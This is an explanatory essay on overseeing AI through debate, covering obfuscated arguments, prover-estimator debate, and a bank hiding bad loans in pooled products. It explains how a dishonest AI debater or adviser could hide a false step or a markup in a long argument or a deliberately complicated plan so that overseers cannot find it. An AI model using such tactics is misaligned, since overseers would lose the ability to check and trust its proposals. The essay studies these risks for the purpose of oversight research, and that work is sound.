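A bank that had to shuffle its assets with a random-looking rule, such as a scrambled version of the current time, could still try many different times, or rename its assets, and keep the most profitable result. Using the digits of π would leave it less choice, but nobody has proved that they spread assets evenly. One reader of the CITP post suggested that the buyer choose the pools, or that buyer and seller draw them together with a random number generator both could inspect. Either would also take control away from the bank, though a random draw always has some small chance of being unfair.

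Zuckerman's guarantee holds in a more realistic model than the one with coin-flip loans. Assets can depend on shared conditions such as the housing market, as long as good assets do at least as well as bad ones under all conditions. The guarantee limits only the harm from where the bank puts the bad assets, so buyers still bear the loss those assets would cause in random positions. Zuckerman leaves open the case of products built from other pooled products, where Arora and colleagues found the largest effect. In their all-or-nothing version, such a product is almost perfectly safe if the bank is honest but loses almost its entire payment if the bank has overloaded the underlying pools.

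### A false step that neither side can find

Unlike the bank, which knows where its bad loans are, a dishonest debater doesn't have to know which step of its argument is false. Barnes and Christiano described this problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* in 2020, after running debates between people on physics questions. Nobody can feasibly find the false step in such an argument. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being the false one.

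Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, but does not reveal its factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X in the right range and makes two claims, that the large number has no factor below X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but saying which would amount to finding a factor, and that may be infeasible. The same problem recurs if the dishonest debater splits each range again. In the earlier example, where two AIs disagree about how many primes a range contains, halving the range worked only because the AIs had unlimited computing power.

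The honest debater could offer a proof that the fast test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that this proof also contains a mistake somewhere, though it is hard to say where. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument, and the debaters disagree about whether it is likely to contain a mistake. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

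Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might tell these two arguments apart, since factoring a number is known to be much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no such clue in the physics debates, and they believed a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. The debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were correct, and that otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, some of the claims are probably false, but they sound like what an honest debater would say.

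Honest arguments were not much easier to judge. In two partly written examples, less than half of the argument already ran to about 30 statements, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to side with the honest debater. Experts also rely on intuition they can't easily turn into steps for a layperson. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can trust arguments short enough for random checks to find a mistake, and arguments that fail only if many steps are false.

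The adviser's case for the four contracts contains no false step. But suppose the adviser proposes 1,000 contracts and values each so that the total comes to 100. The critic knows that a dealer sells the same package for 97, so at least one valuation is too high, but doesn't know which. If the critic can win only by naming a wrong valuation, the overseer will approve the package. The overseer should let the critic use the dealer's price, which is evidence that the whole package is overvalued even if nobody finds the mistake.

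### Giving probabilities instead of naming the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making an AI write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large change to a program, though, the AI would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, which could take more work than the AI can do.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the AI leave most of the argument unwritten. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, never has to say where the mistake is and gives only probabilities. A debate goes as follows:

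1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives the probability of every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random, using those probabilities, and works out whether it would make the claim true. The prover gains if this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
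5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person's judgment of the remaining claim replaces the random draw.

The estimator gains whatever the prover loses. The prover also gets a small reward at the start if an answer drawn at random using the estimator's first probability matches the prover's own.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. In an ordinary debate, the critic has to pick one and is wrong nine times out of ten. Here, the estimator can say that the claim is false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each is 90% likely to be true. These statements are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 4.

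The prover then picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If the subclaim is true, the prover gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and if it is false, the prover loses 0.9. Since the prover is guessing, the average result is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover also averages zero if it says that 90% is too high. To do better, it would need to know more than the estimator about where the false subclaim is.

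### The true arguments that the rules reject

A dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a true argument. If all ten subclaims are true, it can still say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and gains only 0.1, although the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the mistakes are connected. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. With 1,200 studies, 800 are in favour, and about 200 of these, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each supporting study has a 5% chance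 of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, so the same 5% chance per step could make its conclusion wrong up to half the time.

The designer of the debate chooses ρ in advance, and each round counts ρ times as much as the one before, so an honest prover can recover in a later round what it lost earlier to the estimator's lies. But honesty guarantees the prover a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the prover breaks up a claim. If d is 5, that is 1/64 for a ρ of 2, but 1/1,000,000 for a ρ of 10. A high ρ allows more delicate arguments but makes the reward for honesty too small to train on.

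Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover earns at least this reward on nearly every question, against any estimator, if its argument is stable and it can answer all of its own subclaims. They also prove that if the prover lies, an estimator with only moderately more computing power can limit the prover's average reward to roughly what its correct answers would earn. The second result doesn't require stability, so unstable arguments can make the method useless but not unsafe. In theory, a prover that maximises its reward will therefore answer almost every question correctly, provided that good arguments exist.

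The estimator's work is only guaranteed to be "moderately more" if the prover splits each claim into very few parts, because the bound grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof also only shows that a suitable estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it uses the correct answers, which nobody has in a real debate, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. Even then, the judge won't be right every time, because the rewards favour correct answers only on average.

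An earlier preprint defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the paper's six authors found the error and fixed it in the 2026 version.

Barnes commented on the earlier version under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). She praised the mathematics but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She said the method doesn't solve the original examples, and the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked whether it wasn't significant that false arguments now lose. Barnes replied that an overseer could always have rejected every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting the honest ones. Her objection still applies to the corrected version, which also rejects a long chain of reasoning if the designer has set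 ρ low. The method does add a reward for finding a stable argument where one exists.

In the same discussion, Irving said that the estimator must know whatever the prover knows. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it could hide things from the estimator. Charlie Steiner, a reader, pointed out that the prover could also steer the debate towards claims that people systematically misjudge, and Irving agreed that human bias was a big problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things a safety argument based on debate would need.

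### Making the proposer do the work

With both Zuckerman's fixed network and prover-estimator debate, the overseer doesn't have to find the flaw. Instead, the bank has to use the given network, and the prover has to find a stable argument. These requirements also burden an honest proposer, since the bank may have a good reason to group its loans differently and the prover may know a true answer that it can't support with a stable argument. But an honest proposer benefits from being checkable, as the bank did when buyers could verify its pools.

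The fixed network gives a stronger guarantee than debate. It covers every set of assets that fits the model, however much computing power the bank has, while debate's guarantee is an average and depends on two well-matched AIs. But the network prevents only one kind of trick, so a bank that uses it correctly can still overcharge for every product. Debate can be used on any question that the judge understands.

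The overseer can apply the same idea to the client's adviser by accepting only plans made of deposits and exchange-listed options, with the price and payoff of each stated. A computer can then add up the payoffs and compare the total with simpler combinations. The overseer should set this format before seeing a proposal, because an adviser that can choose among several formats can try them all and submit the one that best hides the markup, like a bank that tries different shuffles.

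Plans with several kinds of content may need several formats. Mathematical claims are unstable because every step matters, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking for machine-checked proofs of them and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. For code, the evidence could be a large set of tests. No single test shows that the program works, but if the tests are varied enough, the program is unlikely to pass nearly all of them and still be badly wrong.

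### How likely is such a flaw in an ordinary plan?

The bank's trick requires private information about which parts are bad, freedom to arrange thousands of parts, and a payoff that collapses at a threshold. Most plans people would ask an AI for lack at least one of these. A company that uses an AI to assign thousands of suppliers to hundreds of projects might come close to having all three, if the AI knows which suppliers are unreliable and a project fails once too many deliveries are late. But the AI would also need a reason to make particular projects fail.

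The disguised plans in finance and tax law have been much simpler. The four contracts form only 11 groups, Vokata needed at most two listed options to beat a structured note, and Gregory's scheme had four steps. A computer could search all of these quickly if someone specified what to look for. A seller doesn't need a computationally hard problem to hide a markup if customers overlook one spread over four contracts.

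An AI adviser could still start with a simple plan and complicate it on purpose. The adviser would then know the simple version, while the overseer would have to search for it. In the worst case, even checking whether two plans are equivalent is too slow. We don't know how often an AI could make a business plan that hard to simplify without making it look suspicious.

Obfuscated arguments are a more immediate concern because people produced them in plain English, without cryptography. But Barnes wrote in 2025 that her recipe might not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

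Unintended flaws are probably the most common. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a proposed code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't say where they are, and the programmer may not know either. An overseer who has to name a bug before rejecting the change will approve it. The overseer can instead send it back and ask for smaller functions with tests. If an AI wrote the change, rewriting it takes little effort, and the overseer doesn't have to decide whether the AI was careless or hiding something.
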